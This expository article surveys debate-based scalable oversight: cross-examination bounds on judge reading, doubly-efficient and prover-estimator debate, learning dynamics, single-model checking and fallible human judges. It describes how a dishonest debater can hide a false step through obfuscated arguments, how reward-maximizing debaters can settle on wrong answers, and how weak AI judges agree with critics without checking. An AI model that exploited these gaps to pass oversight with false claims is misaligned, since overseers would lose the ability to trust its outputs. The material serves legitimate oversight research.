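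*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a program. A second model claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first model traces through the function, and the second disputes a call to a library, until they disagree only about which version of the library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

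### How many bits the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked how little a judge needs to read. Two debaters argue about a yes-or-no function f of n input bits, one claiming that the answer is 0 and the other that it is 1. The debate query complexity of f is the fewest bits, from the input and the transcript together, that a judge can read while the honest debater can still force the right verdict. The transcript can be any length.

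The main technique is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of s logic gates, each with two inputs, computes f. Alice claims the output is 0, and Bob claims it is 1.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob gives the number of a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. If Alice's own final value is 1, he points to that instead.
3. The judge reads Bob's number, then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs.
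4. Bob wins if he is right about the gate, and Alice wins if he isn't.

If every value follows from its inputs, the final value must be correct. A false final value therefore means that at least one gate is wrong, and Bob can find it by running the computation himself. If Alice made no mistake, any accusation fails the check. The number of a gate takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads at most

$$\log_2 s + 3 \text{ bits}.$$

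For a trillion gates, log₂ s is about 39.9, so the gate number takes 40 bits and the total is 43. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit. At one bit per second, the judge would finish in under a minute, while reading all of Alice's values would take about 32,000 years.

No protocol can do much better for a function that depends on all n of its input bits. If a judge reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, there are fewer than $2^\ell$ different bits the judge could ever read. Every input bit must be among them, so ℓ has to be at least about log₂ n. For example, the judge needs to read about 20 bits to decide whether a string of a million bits contains an even number of ones. Choosing bits at random and accepting a wrong verdict up to a third of the time would reduce this by at most about three bits.

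The most general result covers every problem that efficient debate can decide. A debate is efficient if its length and the judge's work grow no faster than some power of n. Irving and colleagues had shown that such debates can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory, however long they take. But the judge might have to read the whole debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied cross-examination to the judge's own work. Alice writes out the calculation the judge would have done, and Bob points to a wrong step. This reduces the reading to O(log n) bits, or at most a constant times log n.

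They give the example of a million-bit input, which they say takes only around 20 queries however complex the problem. This figure leaves out the constant. If judging the original debate takes a circuit of n³ gates, the bound is 63 bits, which is still very few.

### When a step needs a human judgment

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) studies computations in which some steps, unlike checking a logic gate, require a human judgment, such as whether a passage in a contract is acceptable. It also drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge have a manageable amount of work.

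The protocol is again cross-examination. If the disputed step is a human judgment, the judge asks a person. The number of human judgments stays constant as the number of steps in the computation, T, grows. The honest debater's work grows as T log T, slightly faster than the work of doing the task. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

The debaters rely on many more human judgments than this, but they predict them. To win, a debater must accurately predict what people would say at each step, but an actual person answers only the question the judge asks. After training, no person takes part, and users trust the first model's answer unless the second model objects.

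Amplification needs more decisions from H than debate does. Without distillation, H makes decisions throughout the whole tree, 2.8 million of them for ten levels. In debate, the models split all the questions into subquestions, and H judges only the end of one path.

Distillation greatly narrows the gap, because H then makes about five decisions per question, compared with one in the simplest debate. If debate needed only the 100,000 questions in the worked example, it would take 100,000 judgments instead of 500,000. It might need more questions, because the debaters learn only who won and have to discover good arguments by trial and error, while X can learn from H's subquestions how to approach a problem.

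### The constant when people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question, so the 2024 paper also treats a human judgment as random, and the debaters argue about probabilities. In the paper's example, one model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because it estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the other model objects, the judge puts the question to many people. The first model wins if close to 75% of them see a flaw.

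The number of judgments needed grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the final result is to small changes in people's answers. K is low if the result is an average over many answers, but very high if the result is whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, since changing a single answer reverses it.

For K = 1, the published protocol asks for

$$192 \times 150^2 \times \ln 100 \approx 20 \text{ million}$$

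human answers to settle one objection. That is a constant in the mathematical sense, but it is 40 times the total for the worked example. Mathematicians rarely try to make such constants small, and a tighter analysis would surely help. Still, the judge has to detect a difference of 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. Estimating a share of 75% with a typical error of half that takes about 270,000 answers. With a margin of ten points, 75 answers would do, but the proof would no longer apply.

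### How many questions training takes

These theorems count judgments per question and assume that the debaters already know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn this. In each round, a Proposer answers a new question, a Responder argues against the answer, and both see the verdict but never the correct answer. The paper counts how often the Proposer's answer is wrong.

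Rewarding the debaters for winning can fail badly. In one example, the Proposer may start with a wrong answer and a weak argument, and the Responder never tries the reply that would refute it. The Responder still counts as playing optimally because a perfect Proposer would beat every reply. On average, at least a quarter of the answers are wrong, however long training lasts. If each debater instead minimizes its regret, the number of losses it could have avoided, the expected number of wrong answers in the same example is at most 1.5.

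In another example, even debaters who minimize regret can be wrong in half of all rounds, while two who cooperate make at most one mistake. Cooperating debaters choose their arguments to learn as much as possible from each verdict. But developers would have to trust both models to look for the truth together, and debate was meant to avoid relying on that trust.

Wrong verdicts can cause more mistakes in debate than wrong labels do in comparable ordinary learning. If debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can raise the number to the order of d × k. In ordinary learning, k wrong labels add only a little more than k mistakes. Suppose d is 10 and the judge is wrong in 1% of 100,000 rounds, which is 1,000 wrong verdicts. Debaters could then make on the order of 10,000 mistakes, compared with roughly 1,000 for ordinary learning. These are worst cases from constructed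 examples, so they don't predict how many judgments a real training run would need, but they suggest that a few careful verdicts could be more useful than many quick ones.

### Errors that nobody can find

Cross-examination depends on Bob finding the wrong step in Alice's argument, and sometimes he can't, even when he knows there is one. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number isn't prime, so one of her claims must be false. Bob would have to factor the number to find out which one, and that could take too long on any computer. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also come up in experiments with debate.

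Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. For the transit designs, she would have to justify every cost and assumption in advance, including those nobody disputes.

Prover-estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper, lets her leave most of this out. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then has to pick a subclaim whose probability he got wrong and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. If one of q subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 1/q and she gains little. A human makes a judgment only in the last round.

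This protocol rejects correct arguments that are too fragile. It requires a limit, ρ, on how strongly the result can depend on small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. The reward for honesty also becomes faint. With d levels, Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee an honest Alice an average payoff of only

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}.$$

For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256. If payoffs typically vary by about one point between debates, it would take about 65,000 debates, each ending in a human judgment, before the average payoff began to stand out from the noise. The paper's original version also had an error in its main theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrected by changing the definition of fragility.

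Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Suppose Alice argues that most papers on a topic support her claim, and says that two thirds of them do. If at most half do, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it. Bob can pick one of the papers she counted at random and have at least a 1/4 chance of catching a false statement, even if he doesn't know which statements are false. If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support her claim, one false statement would be enough to change the result, so Bob can object that her argument is too fragile, and she loses.

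With three levels of this kind, each run takes one human check and exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/64, so 191 runs are enough to expose it with 95% probability. A full tree with 99 papers at every split would have about 970,000 claims at the bottom.

Li and colleagues also prove that the number of judgments must grow at least in proportion to $\rho^d$ if a protocol treats human judgment as a black box. But this total includes both the judgments a person makes and those an honest Bob predicts. If Bob has time to go through the entire tree, a single human judgment is enough. Developers can therefore save human time by using more computation, until the tree becomes too large even for the models.

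### Checking a model that has no honest opponent

Debate also needs two equally able models, at least one of which argues for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) doubts that developers can count on this and shows how to check a single model. The method requires the final result to stay the same even if a small share ε of the human judgments behind it are wrong. The model commits to all the judgments it used and proves that its result follows from them. If the result is false, more than a share ε of those judgments must be wrong, so a random sample of about 1/ε will probably include a wrong one. With ε = 1%, checking 299 judgments catches a false result with 95% probability.

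If the result depends on every judgment being right, H has to check them all. Chen and colleagues suggest reducing this dependence by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes such checks more efficient by returning the model to a saved state before each question, so it can't adapt its answers to earlier questions. In the paper's experiment, a computation made up to 67 million calls to an outside judge, and checking it took a median of about 76 calls. The judge was a small program that recognizes handwritten digits, so the experiment counted queries but didn't measure human work.

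### Judges who make mistakes

Most of this theory treats human judgments as the definition of a correct answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead assumes that the person checking can be wrong. Its protocol rejects a claim that fails any one of a series of checks. Adding checks makes false claims less likely to pass, but also increases the chance of rejecting a true claim by mistake.

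Suppose each check exposes a false claim a quarter of the time. Eleven checks reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to about 4%, assuming H makes no mistakes in the claim's favor. If H wrongly fails a true claim in 2% of checks, a true claim passes all eleven 80% of the time. At a 5% error rate, it passes only 57% of the time. Smaller checks help only if H makes fewer mistakes on them.

Developers also cannot safely assume that an AI judge would do as well as H. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Elasky and colleagues report that the weak AI judges they tested often seemed to agree with a critic without checking.
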